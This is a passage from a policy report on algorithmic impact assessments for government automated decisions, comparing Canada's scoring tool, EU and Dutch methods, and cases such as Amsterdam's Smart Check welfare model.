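The agency then writes a privacy plan, sets up an audit trail and documents its appeal process. On the second attempt it earns 62 points, or 80.5%. Taking 15% off the raw score gives 0.85 × 54% = 45.9%, in Level II. Under the 2023 text, the software could now refuse or stop a subsidy without human involvement. The 2024 proposal would still have let it decide alone, but humans would have checked quality and been able to override it.

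There is a reasonable argument for the deduction. Good data and a working appeal process reduce the risk of harm, and the prospect of a lower level encourages departments to take these precautions. A human check is also expensive and may catch few errors. For a subsidy calculated by formula, it could well be worth giving up the human decision in exchange for better data.

An agency's privacy plan is a poor reason to let software stop a tenant's subsidy. The plan does not reduce what the tenant loses or make the software better at judging whether her excuse was reasonable. The score cannot reflect this because it is a single number for the whole project. Officials could avoid the problem by assessing the granting and stopping of subsidies as separate systems, though each would then have its own paperwork.

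The arithmetic has other weaknesses. With 61 mitigation points the agency would get no deduction, and with 62 it would get the full deduction, so one answer can decide whether tenants have a human decision-maker. The deduction can move projects with raw scores from 51% to about 58% from Level III to Level II. It can also move those from 76% to 88% from Level IV to Level III, where they no longer need the Treasury Board's approval. A department can earn the deduction without any points for consultation, since full marks for everything else would give it 67 of 77 points, or 87%.

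Because the scores for each area are added together, a low score in one can offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score like that, but the example shows how much the level depends on areas such as data, which can contribute more points than impact can.

The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on a mitigation question, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on a risk question it treats an unknown risk as a low one. If the housing agency never found out whether its electricity data were biased, it would score fewer points than an agency that had checked and found a problem. Giving unknown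 risks the highest score would encourage officials to investigate them.

The assessment also depends on departments answering honestly and well. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, noted that Canada's process relies on self-assessment. Outside experts provide some check, and the 2024 proposal would have them review the completed questionnaire along with the system. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only for Levels 2, 3 and 4, so a project that wrongly scored itself at Level 1 would not need one. A model for managing the workload of Canada's employment insurance program scored at Level 1. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists its raw score as 30, with 29 mitigation points, too few for a deduction. Under the rules that applied to it, the model needed no expert review and no notice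 to clients. That may be appropriate for a tool that sorts work for officers, but readers have to rely on the department's answers.

A score is useful for matching safeguards to risk, because two teams that give the same answers get the same duties and anybody can recalculate a published result. It is much less useful for deciding whether a system should exist, since even a project that scored 100% could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it. The score also does not determine whether a system is legal, which the directive deals with separately through the duty to consult lawyers.

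### Safeguards, the decision to proceed and what follows

Once officials know the risks, they need a safeguard for each serious one and some evidence that it works. In a checklist on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises that high-risk processing needs more formal and fail-safe arrangements, while lighter ones may suit low-risk uses. In either case, the institution should define the oversight clearly, document it and support it with training and technical measures.

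A good entry in the plan for the share-house problem would be that the software ignores regular payments from housemates, that testers have confirmed this on 300 new files, and that a named manager will suspend automatic refusals if the error rate for share houses goes above 5% in any month. This would be better than a vague promise to monitor accuracy because someone could later check whether the manager had kept the commitment.

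The person who decides whether to proceed should sign a short statement of reasons covering the remaining risks, the alternatives considered and any conditions. The options include going ahead, running a limited trial, automating only part of the process, and stopping. Sacher and Santow's submission to the Attorney-General's Department lists circumstances in which government should not automate at all, including when automation would unjustifiably affect human rights, lack a legal basis, reduce accuracy overall or for a particular group, or produce results that cannot be explained. One serious failure on such a list is enough to stop the project, whereas a score could let strengths in other areas make up for it.

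Canadian departments must publish the final assessment in English and French on the government's open data portal before the system goes into use. For Levels II to IV, they must also publish the experts' review or a plain-language summary of it. This gives outsiders a chance to object before the first decision, although they have little time if a department publishes the day before launch.

Departments in Canada must then review the assessment on a schedule they set and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, operate in a rapidly changing environment or are rated Level III or IV. A review triggered only by changes to the system could miss a change in the law, such as the one that made Australia's automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments unlawful.

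Keeping the test files makes reassessment much less work. The housing agency could rerun its 1,000 files after every update from the supplier and look into each changed answer. Sacher and Santow argue that government should use AI in administrative decisions only if it can show that the results for common inputs do not get worse over time. The files need updating when the law changes, since some of the correct answers will be different.

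### Three European approaches

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The duty also covers private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

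This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, is 2 December 2027. Article 27 is in the same chapter, so its start date moves too. Public authorities may have longer for older systems, which the 2024 Act gave them until August 2030 to bring into line. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments clarify which systems benefit from the Act's grace period.

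The trigger is narrower than Canada's because the Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that carries out rules written entirely by people. The model that scores households for undeclared occupants would need an Article 27 assessment, but the part of the software that calculates subsidies probably would not, even though it caused the share-house errors. Robodebt's averaging probably would not have needed one either.

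The Dutch method covers more systems, as it is meant for any algorithm a public body is considering, whether or not the algorithm learns from data. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, for the interior ministry in 2021. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* includes it among many recent methods. No general law made it compulsory, although in 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives called for it to be mandatory before public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about people.

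The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its HUDERIA method in November 2024. It is a way to assess the risks and impacts of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method is not binding, so governments can use it or another method to meet their duty to manage risks under the Council's treaty on AI.

An Article 27 assessment has to describe:

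- the process in which the public body will use the system
- how long and how often the body will use it
- the people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The body then sends the result to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and public authorities must put a summary in an EU database. The body does not have to wait for approval. It can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, and must update the information when it goes out of date. Nothing on the list requires the public body to show that the benefits justify the harms, so it could accurately describe a serious harm, name a complaints office and go ahead without changing the project. Other laws, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental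 Rights, might still prohibit the system.

IAMA deals with justification directly. Its early parts cover why the public body wants the algorithm, what data and method it will use, and how officials will act on the output. The last part is a legal test for each fundamental right the algorithm affects. The team identifies the right and any specific legislation on it, then judges how serious the interference is, what aim it serves, whether the algorithm would achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive method would also achieve it, and whether the result is a fair balance. A team that answers these questions candidly may conclude that it should abandon the algorithm. The Dutch court had applied much the same test to SyRI the year before and ruled against the government.

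HUDERIA focuses more on how to judge harm. The team analyses the system's context, engages with the people affected, assesses the risks and plans how to reduce them, then repeats the process as the system changes. For each possible harm, the team considers how serious it would be, how many people it would reach, whether it could be reversed and how likely it is. Losing a rent subsidy by mistake might be unlikely and affect few households, but it could lead to an eviction that no refund would undo. Under HUDERIA, the team can give that irreversibility the weight it deserves, while in Canada's tool reversibility is one of many items in a sum. But two teams using HUDERIA could reach different conclusions from the same facts, and an outsider would find it harder to show that one of them was wrong.

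The methods also differ in the weight they give consultation. An early Council of Europe working draft made the views of those affected a required input, and engagement remains one of HUDERIA's four parts. Article 27 does not require consultation, and the Act's preamble only suggests it where appropriate.

IAMA's legal test and Canada's published score would work well together for a public body with limited time. The legal test can show that a system is unacceptable, and the score can determine how much checking an acceptable one needs.

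### The Commission's four questions applied to the rent subsidy

The Australian Human Rights Commission wants the assessment to cover human rights, discretion, human review and legislation. The housing agency's plan has problems in all four areas. The right response to such problems can be either to redesign the plan or to reject it.

The rights at stake include social security, housing, privacy and equality. Suppose 1,800 of the 60,000 households score high for the risk of an undeclared occupant. Investigators visit 500 of them and find an undeclared occupant in only 60, or 12%. At that rate, 1,584 of the 1,800 would be innocent, and if 40% of those did not answer the letter within 14 days, about 630 innocent households would lose their subsidy. The model may also discriminate against people who run medical equipment at home, since they use more electricity. The agency could use a less intrusive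 method and ask every tenant once a year who lives in the home. The assessor should therefore refuse the model.

Even if the agency abandons the model, it may later write to a tenant because of a neighbour's complaint, and stopping her payment when she does not reply would still make her disprove the allegation. Sacher and Santow want agencies to avoid reversing the burden of proof in this way. The agency should redesign the process so that payments continue until an officer has evidence of a change in the household. The share-house errors also come under human rights, because they deny people a benefit they are entitled to, but an assessor would notice them only in the test results.

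Examining where the decision involves discretion leads to a redesign. The Act obliges the agency to pay anyone who meets the income and rent conditions, so software can apply those conditions once the testers are satisfied. To stop a payment, the agency must assess the tenant's excuse and then choose whether to act on that finding. The software could gather the file and send the letter, while an officer would make both judgements after hearing from the tenant and enter each one separately on the screen.

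If officers reviewing a decision could only correct a tenant's data and rerun the program, as in aged care, they could not help the woman with two housemates, whose data were accurate. Reviewers need the power to apply the Act's definition of income themselves. Rent is usually due every week or two, so a tenant could be evicted before a three-month review ends. The agency should set a time limit in days for reviews and keep paying existing tenants in the meantime. It should not buy software that cannot accept a result entered by an officer.

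Suppose, finally, that the Act lets a computer program decide applications for the subsidy but does not cover stopping payments by computer, and that no law lets power companies hand over customers' records. The agency would have to leave automatic stopping out of the system unless Parliament authorised it, and could not use the electricity data. Legislation could remove both obstacles but would not make the model more accurate, so the agency would still have to refuse the model on human rights grounds.

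The redesigned system would need a new assessment. Without the model and the electricity records, its raw score on the Canadian scale might fall from 91 points to 71, which is 42% of the maximum. That would put it in Level II even without a deduction for mitigation. The software would decide only grants and refusals based on fixed criteria.

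## Whether assessments change what agencies do

In the rent subsidy example, officials carried out an honest assessment, found serious faults and dropped the scoring model. Real agencies may do none of this. Evidence about assessments therefore has to cover whether agencies carry them out, whether the assessments are honest and complete, whether they lead anyone to alter or stop a system, and whether the people affected end up better off.

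Official figures exist on whether agencies carry out assessments, but most cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate. There is less evidence on whether the assessments are honest and complete, and it comes mainly from a small Dutch study and an English court case. The evidence that assessments change or stop systems consists of individual cases, the best documented of which is in Amsterdam. Hardly anyone has measured whether assessments leave people better off.

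### How many agencies carry them out

Canada has required assessments since 2019 and makes departments publish them. At first only the Treasury Board itself had submitted one, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The World Privacy Forum had counted 22 by August 2024, and the immigration department published another, on study permit extensions, on the Open Government Portal in November 2025. The government opened a register of its AI systems the same month. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems at 42 organisations, with about 160 of them (39%) in production.

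The directive covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions and that departments developed or bought after April 2020 (Government of Canada, 2024), so the ratio of 22 to 409 does not show that departments ignore the rule. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, but an internal tool can still support decisions about people. One on the register picks out "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The register also covers only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, and because it lists AI systems, it may leave out rules-based software that needs an assessment.

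Outsiders cannot tell how many assessments are missing. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa noted that only some of the required assessments were on the government's portal and suggested that the register link to them. If the register gave a link or a stated exemption for every system, anyone could count the missing assessments.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). For its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5%, about 22, were in the public algorithm register. DutchNews (2024) reported that 120 of the systems were in regular use, so even if all the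 registered systems were among them, almost 100 systems in regular use were unregistered.

No general law required these organisations to carry out a human rights assessment, so the figures mostly reflect what public bodies do voluntarily. Some of the 167 experimental systems may also have been too new to assess. The auditors saw a more lasting problem in the incentive to classify systems as low risk, which brings fewer duties. Presenting the audit, van Noordt (2024) quoted one organisation that had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk and expected to reclassify some during "the actual classification".

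In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21, which directs federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. These include an impact assessment, testing before use, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using non-compliant systems.

Journalists then asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the results were very uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. It moved four others back to development or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about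 an appeal process for its other two. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories. This left the public with the least information about some of the most important uses, such as Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app that Homeland Security uses in law enforcement operations.

Some agencies instead removed the high-impact label. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both general Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. Reclassifying office software is probably correct, but agencies choose the label that determines whether they have to do an assessment.

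The memorandum also allows an agency to waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers, and FedScoop found almost none. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which it did not class as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can reclassify a system or miss the deadline without obvious penalty.

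### What completed assessments contain

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) reviewed ten completed copies of IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment, for the interior ministry, marking the answers to all 570 questions. In four of the assessments, most answers were complete and well argued. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Asked how open the organisation could be about the workings of its algorithm, several teams answered only "very open".

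In the last part of IAMA, the legal test for each right, 35% of answers were incomplete. Teams most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked at alternatives. Three of the ten assessments never made clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, and four did not properly explain its legal basis. Many teams also described effects on their own organisation when the form asked about effects on citizens.

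The same organisations supplied six privacy assessments, all reasonable to excellent. Privacy assessments are older, the regulator publishes guidance on them, and most of these organisations had privacy lawyers but no human rights lawyer. So it seems likely that many of the poor answers came from inexperience rather than an attempt to hide anything, and that better guidance would help.

Only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry invited sent documents, so the sample is small and probably makes assessments look better than they usually are. The reviewers could judge whether an answer addressed the question, but not whether it was true. However, all five organisations reported that the exercise had started a discussion about ethics that they had hardly had before, so a thin document can follow a useful discussion. The assessments often came late. Some teams were assessing algorithms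 already in use, a task they compared to overdue maintenance, and by then it was too late to seriously discuss whether to have the algorithm at all.

Courts can also judge the quality of an assessment, as the Court of Appeal did in Bridges, the 2020 case about South Wales Police scanning crowds with facial recognition. British law required the police to assess the risks to people's rights before such processing. The High Court had found their written assessment adequate, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because the police had written it assuming they were not infringing the right to private life. As a result, they had not properly assessed the risks and had proposed nothing to curb the excessive discretion that the court found officers had.

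An agency that starts from its own view of the law is unlikely to discover that its view is wrong. The judges found that the police had breached their duty to consider equality, because they had never tried to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police were still required to check.

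The ruling led South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police to commission the National Physical Laboratory to test their software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant differences between groups at the setting the police normally used, but at lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. An assessor would have needed this information in 2017, when the police began the trials, but it took a lawsuit by someone with a campaign group's support to get it.

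### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In developing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, Amsterdam did almost everything that supporters of assessment recommend. Caseworkers in the city look for irregularities in applications and can send doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to do the first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.

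The designers chose a type of model that is fairly easy to interpret. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application and sent any above 0.56 for investigation.

The city also had to decide what would count as fair, and it chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model on four possible measures:

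| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, but flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to be innocent. The measures conflict because the two groups differed in the share of applications that had something to investigate. The table implies that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% for Dutch ones. With such a difference, only a perfect model could make the groups equal on every measure at once, so the city had to choose which measure to equalize. It based its choice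 on the view that needless investigations are harmful and that groups should share that burden equally.

The city consulted its data protection officer, an advisory commission on personal data and the consultancy Deloitte, and all of them approved. In late 2021 it presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. In response, the designers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

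The designers then ran the model on applications that the city had received between April 2021 and March 2022, and had investigators recheck those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. They also tested the existing process, which few agencies do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

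To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. The gap between the nationality groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The change also made the model worse for parents. In the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, officials listed a privacy assessment, an AI impact assessment and an IAMA, and wrote that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

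In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time flagged applicants could face an investigation. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at identifying applications that warranted investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

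The city gives a different account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, where it reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, wrongly flagging fewer people, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. That weakens any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers.

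"Inconclusive" is also a reasonable description of the bias result. Suppose the model flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants and was wrong about half of them, or 80 people. If men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than four times in ten. Even if the model flagged 40% of applicants, with the same error rate, chance would produce such a gap about one time in twelve.

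Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city, recommended in early November 2023 that it end the pilot. He thought the model risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. The project team wanted another 12 months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot because nobody could be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council backed him in April 2024.

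### Whether the Amsterdam assessment succeeded

The written assessments did not stop Smart Check. Officials completed them with favourable conclusions before the pilot, and the one formal consultation that produced advice against the project came 20 months before the city gave it up. The city stopped because it had measured the results on real applications, had made avoiding discrimination a condition of continuing, and had a politician who expected to answer for the outcome. Assessment in a broader sense did help, because without it the designers would not have collected those measurements.

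Other governments checked their models much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency told the journalists that it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam suspended its model after the journalists investigated it, whereas Amsterdam found the bias in its first version before the model affected anybody. The comparison is not fair, because a city that volunteers for so much checking is probably more careful to begin with, but it is the closest one available.

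The city estimated that building and checking the model cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than three months of the projected savings, a modest price for avoiding a system that might have screened applicants for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the city could have spent the money on staff to contact people in need. If the city had followed the Participation Council's advice in 2022, it would have saved part of the money but would not have learned about its own caseworkers' bias.

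It is much less clear that welfare applicants are better off. The city went back to a process that had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own tests. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The pilot also exposed some people to investigations based on the output of a model that turned out to be unreliable. The city could have repeated its earlier method and run the corrected model on a new batch of applications while caseworkers went on deciding. That would have taken more staff time but given the city a proper comparison at no risk to applicants.

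### What older kinds of assessment achieved

Environmental assessment has a much longer record. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The law does not require them to choose the least harmful option. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the law prohibits uninformed agency action but does not prohibit unwise action.

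In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied how environmental impact statements changed two US agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Environmental specialists inside the agencies gained influence over projects, largely because outside groups could read the statements and sue over them. A manager who ignored the specialists risked a long delay in court.

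The law also changed projects in a less visible way. In the 1990s agencies wrote roughly 500 full statements a year and about 50,000 shorter assessments, most of which ended with a decision that no full statement was needed. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that agencies often reached that decision by promising to reduce a project's harm. This is a benefit if they keep the promise, but he found that few agencies went back to check. Canada gives departments a lower risk score if they document enough safeguards, which creates a similar incentive and the same need for later checks.

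Predictions in impact assessments have often been poor. Ralf Buckley (1991) compared forecasts in Australian environmental impact statements with what later happened and put their average accuracy at 44%. Engineers forecasting dust or noise have better-established methods than officials forecasting how a fraud model will treat casual workers, so without testing there is no reason to expect algorithmic assessments to be more accurate.

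How seriously an agency takes a privacy assessment can depend heavily on its staff. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared two American departments that planned to use radio chips in travel documents. The same statute required both to assess the effect on privacy. The State Department treated this as a minor formality, while Homeland Security took it more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and a leader with standing in the department.

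### Assessments written by the body that wants the system

Critics argue that these assessments become paperwork because the same organisation wants the system, chooses its risk label, answers the questions and decides whether the answers are good enough. By the time of the assessment, it has usually spent money on the project, and writing a reassuring paragraph is far cheaper than redesigning the software. Das and colleagues similarly fear that Canada's register could reduce accountability to a "performative compliance exercise". Its entries describe what the tools can do but rarely how staff learn to use them or what happens when they are wrong.

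Worse, the paperwork may protect the system from criticism, as the Ombudsman's report protected Robodebt. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check is an innocent example. After officials last changed it in September 2025, the entry listed the model as out of use but still described it as better than staff at judging applications and fairer to almost every group.

Defenders reply that the incentive changes if the agency must publish the assessment, outsiders review it, and someone has the power to reject the system. Some evidence supports each part of this argument.

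Publication gives outsiders information they can use. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes the Canadian immigration department's assessments as the main public source of information about its automated systems, and reports that they improved when people from other disciplines joined the computer specialists. Nearly half of Canada's published assessments concern that department, so immigration lawyers can use them but welfare lawyers mostly cannot. Amsterdam went further and gave journalists its code and aggregate test data. Publication works badly if nobody with the time and skill reads the material.

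Outside review has a stronger record because the reviewer can reach a conclusion without the agency's cooperation. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that flagged people for benefit fraud investigations. Journalists had reported in November 2024 that the model was discriminatory, and the data protection authority had stepped in the following June. The Dutch Court of Audit and the English Court of Appeal also found faults that the agencies had missed or left uncorrected. But all these reviews came after the systems were in use. For the proposal to work as intended, the review has to happen earlier, while agency staff can still use its findings.

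The power to refuse is the least tested of the three. In Amsterdam, an elected official used it against his own project team. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop a high-impact use that falls short, but they enforce this themselves. Refusal also has drawbacks that may not affect an outside reviewer. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm that screened applications for personal care budgets, the Court of Audit pointed out that staff would have more manual work and get fewer warnings of misuse. A reviewer who is blamed only for approving bad systems will refuse some good ones. Reviewers should therefore have to compare a system with the process it would replace, as Amsterdam's designers did, and not with a perfect one.

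Critics who call impact assessments paperwork are right about those that an agency writes, files and judges for itself. Evidence from older assessments suggests that assessments change what agencies do when outsiders can read them and act on them, and that the agency also needs a few capable staff who want the assessment to be honest. Even then, assessments do not protect people if nobody re-evaluates later. Gemeente Rotterdam's published review of its own controls found that staff were carrying out IAMAs but that later re-evaluation was still insufficient.

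### Evidence that would settle the question

Governments could learn more about whether assessments change what agencies do, at little cost, by keeping a register of every system that needs one, including those that officials abandoned and why. Published assessments leave out projects that were dropped before there was anything to publish. If assessments work mainly by stopping bad projects early, current records miss most of the benefit.

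Agencies could also keep a copy of each system as it was before the assessment and run both versions on the same test files. If the errors in 1,000 files fall from 40 to 25, the assessment probably changed something that matters to applicants. If the two versions give identical answers across many systems, the assessments are not improving accuracy, although they might still have led to better notices or reviews. A year later, auditors could compare the error rates officials predicted with the actual ones, as Buckley did for environmental forecasts.

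Neither method shows whether a legal duty makes people better off than they would be without it. That requires a comparison group. A government with 80 existing systems of moderate risk and enough assessors for 40 a year could choose by lot which 40 to assess first. At the end of the year, independent officers would decide 200 cases from each of the 80 systems again, without seeing the original results. At 20 minutes a case, this would take about 5,300 hours, or a year's work for three to four officers.

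If error rates vary between systems by about five percentage points, the trial would probably detect a three-point improvement but would miss a one-point improvement. The government would have to assess high-risk systems immediately and keep them out of the draw. Since it could not assess all 80 systems in the first year, drawing lots would not delay the work overall. Auditors should also record how long each assessment postponed any improvement to the service, because the delay harms people waiting for a benefit. If the assessed systems made no fewer errors than the others, the government would do better to spend the money on auditing decisions after systems are in use.

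## What the law should require and who should enforce it

Governments are writing rules on automated decisions before anybody has run a trial like that, so they have to rely on the evidence they have. They must decide whether to put the duty in a statute or an internal policy, whether it should cover AI or all automation, whether it should apply to every system or only risky ones, and whether anyone outside the agency should be able to stop a system.

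### AI or all automation

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), issued by the government's technology adviser, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), already requires agencies to assess AI. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025. Staff must check every new AI use against a list of criteria during the design phase and record the result (DTA, *AI use case impact assessment*). If the use meets any of the criteria, they must assess its impact. Each use needs an accountable officer and an entry in an internal register (DTA, 2025). For high-risk uses, a board or senior executive must take charge, review the use every year and report the remaining risks to the DTA, according to a summary by ACS (2025), the professional body for technology workers. Agencies have until mid-December 2026 to begin the assessments.

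The policy would probably have missed Robodebt, the Targeted Compliance Framework and the aged care tool, because all three were rules-based. The first version of the policy adopted the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a program that follows written instructions hardly does that. Chaney (2026) reached the same conclusion about Robodebt and the aged care tool in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the paper behind the independent MP's bill. The aged care tool also went live six weeks before the current version of the policy took effect.

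These failures show that a duty to assess only AI systems would have done nothing about most of the known harm. They do not prove that rules-based systems are more dangerous. If nine in ten government systems are rules-based and both kinds fail equally often, three failures picked at random would all be rules-based about 73% of the time.

The duty to assess should cover formulas as well as learned models. Officials could have found Robodebt's fault by checking the calculation by hand, yet they still sent out the debts. Supporters of an AI-only duty can reply that a learned model has faults that nobody can find by reading its instructions, and that governments have used ordinary software for decades. These points justify asking more questions about a model, but not exempting formulas.

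Australian law already has a wider trigger, in the privacy disclosure duty that begins on 10 December 2026. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) lists its three conditions:

- A computer program makes the decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information.

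Even a spreadsheet with formulas can meet these conditions. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* adds that the conditions may apply even where a person makes the final decision. All three Australian systems would have met them, so Parliament could require an impact assessment whenever the same conditions are met. Agencies would then have to search their systems only once.

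The Australian Human Rights Commission's view that the law should regulate decisions and not technologies is also a reason to cover all automation. Taken literally, though, it would mean that the use of a computer played no part in triggering an assessment. A manager who orders 40 officers to refuse every hardship request from anyone earning over $900 a fortnight has fettered their discretion without any software. In a related argument about Britain, Summers's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* proposes reforming the general rules that govern public decisions and letting the need for empathy, judgement or discretion determine how far a human is involved.

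The Commission's principle works well for the standards a decision has to meet. A benefit refusal needs a legal basis and honest reasons whether a person or a program produces it. But a duty to check something beforehand needs a clear trigger, and the start of automation provides one. It is also when one person's mistake begins to repeat in every case. Legislators can therefore require an assessment before a public body automates decisions, and still apply the same legal standards to people and programs.

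### A statute or an internal policy

An internal policy is much easier to correct than an Act. The Digital Transformation Agency replaced the first version of its AI policy after about 15 months, and Canada has built its assessment system on a Treasury Board directive that officials can amend without a vote in Parliament. Technology changes quickly, so a questionnaire fixed in an Act would soon contain outdated questions.

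The same flexibility lets a government drop the rules. The White House replaced its 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI within about a year, after a change of president. A policy also applies only to the bodies that the government can direct in this way. Australia's policy applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally part of the Commonwealth. The National Disability Insurance Agency is a separate corporation, so the policy does not bind it, although Parliament has just allowed the agency to automate discretionary decisions.

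A benefit recipient normally cannot ask a court to enforce an internal policy, and Chaney doubts that anyone else enforces these policies reliably. She notes that it is unclear whether the Digital Transformation Agency checks compliance, and cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply. Nearly 80% of the 761 constituents who answered her survey wanted mandatory rules in legislation. People who answer an MP's survey about automation are probably more worried about it than other constituents, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion.

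A statute creates a rule that an agency cannot waive for itself and provides a basis for going to court. But even a statute needs someone to enforce it. The Robodebt scheme breached social security legislation for more than four years.

Parliament can get most of the advantages of both an Act and regulations by using the two together. The Act would contain the duty, the trigger, the requirement to publish and the consequences of non-compliance, while regulations would contain the questionnaire. Officials could then replace a question that no longer worked, but they could not abolish the assessment.

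### The Chaney bill

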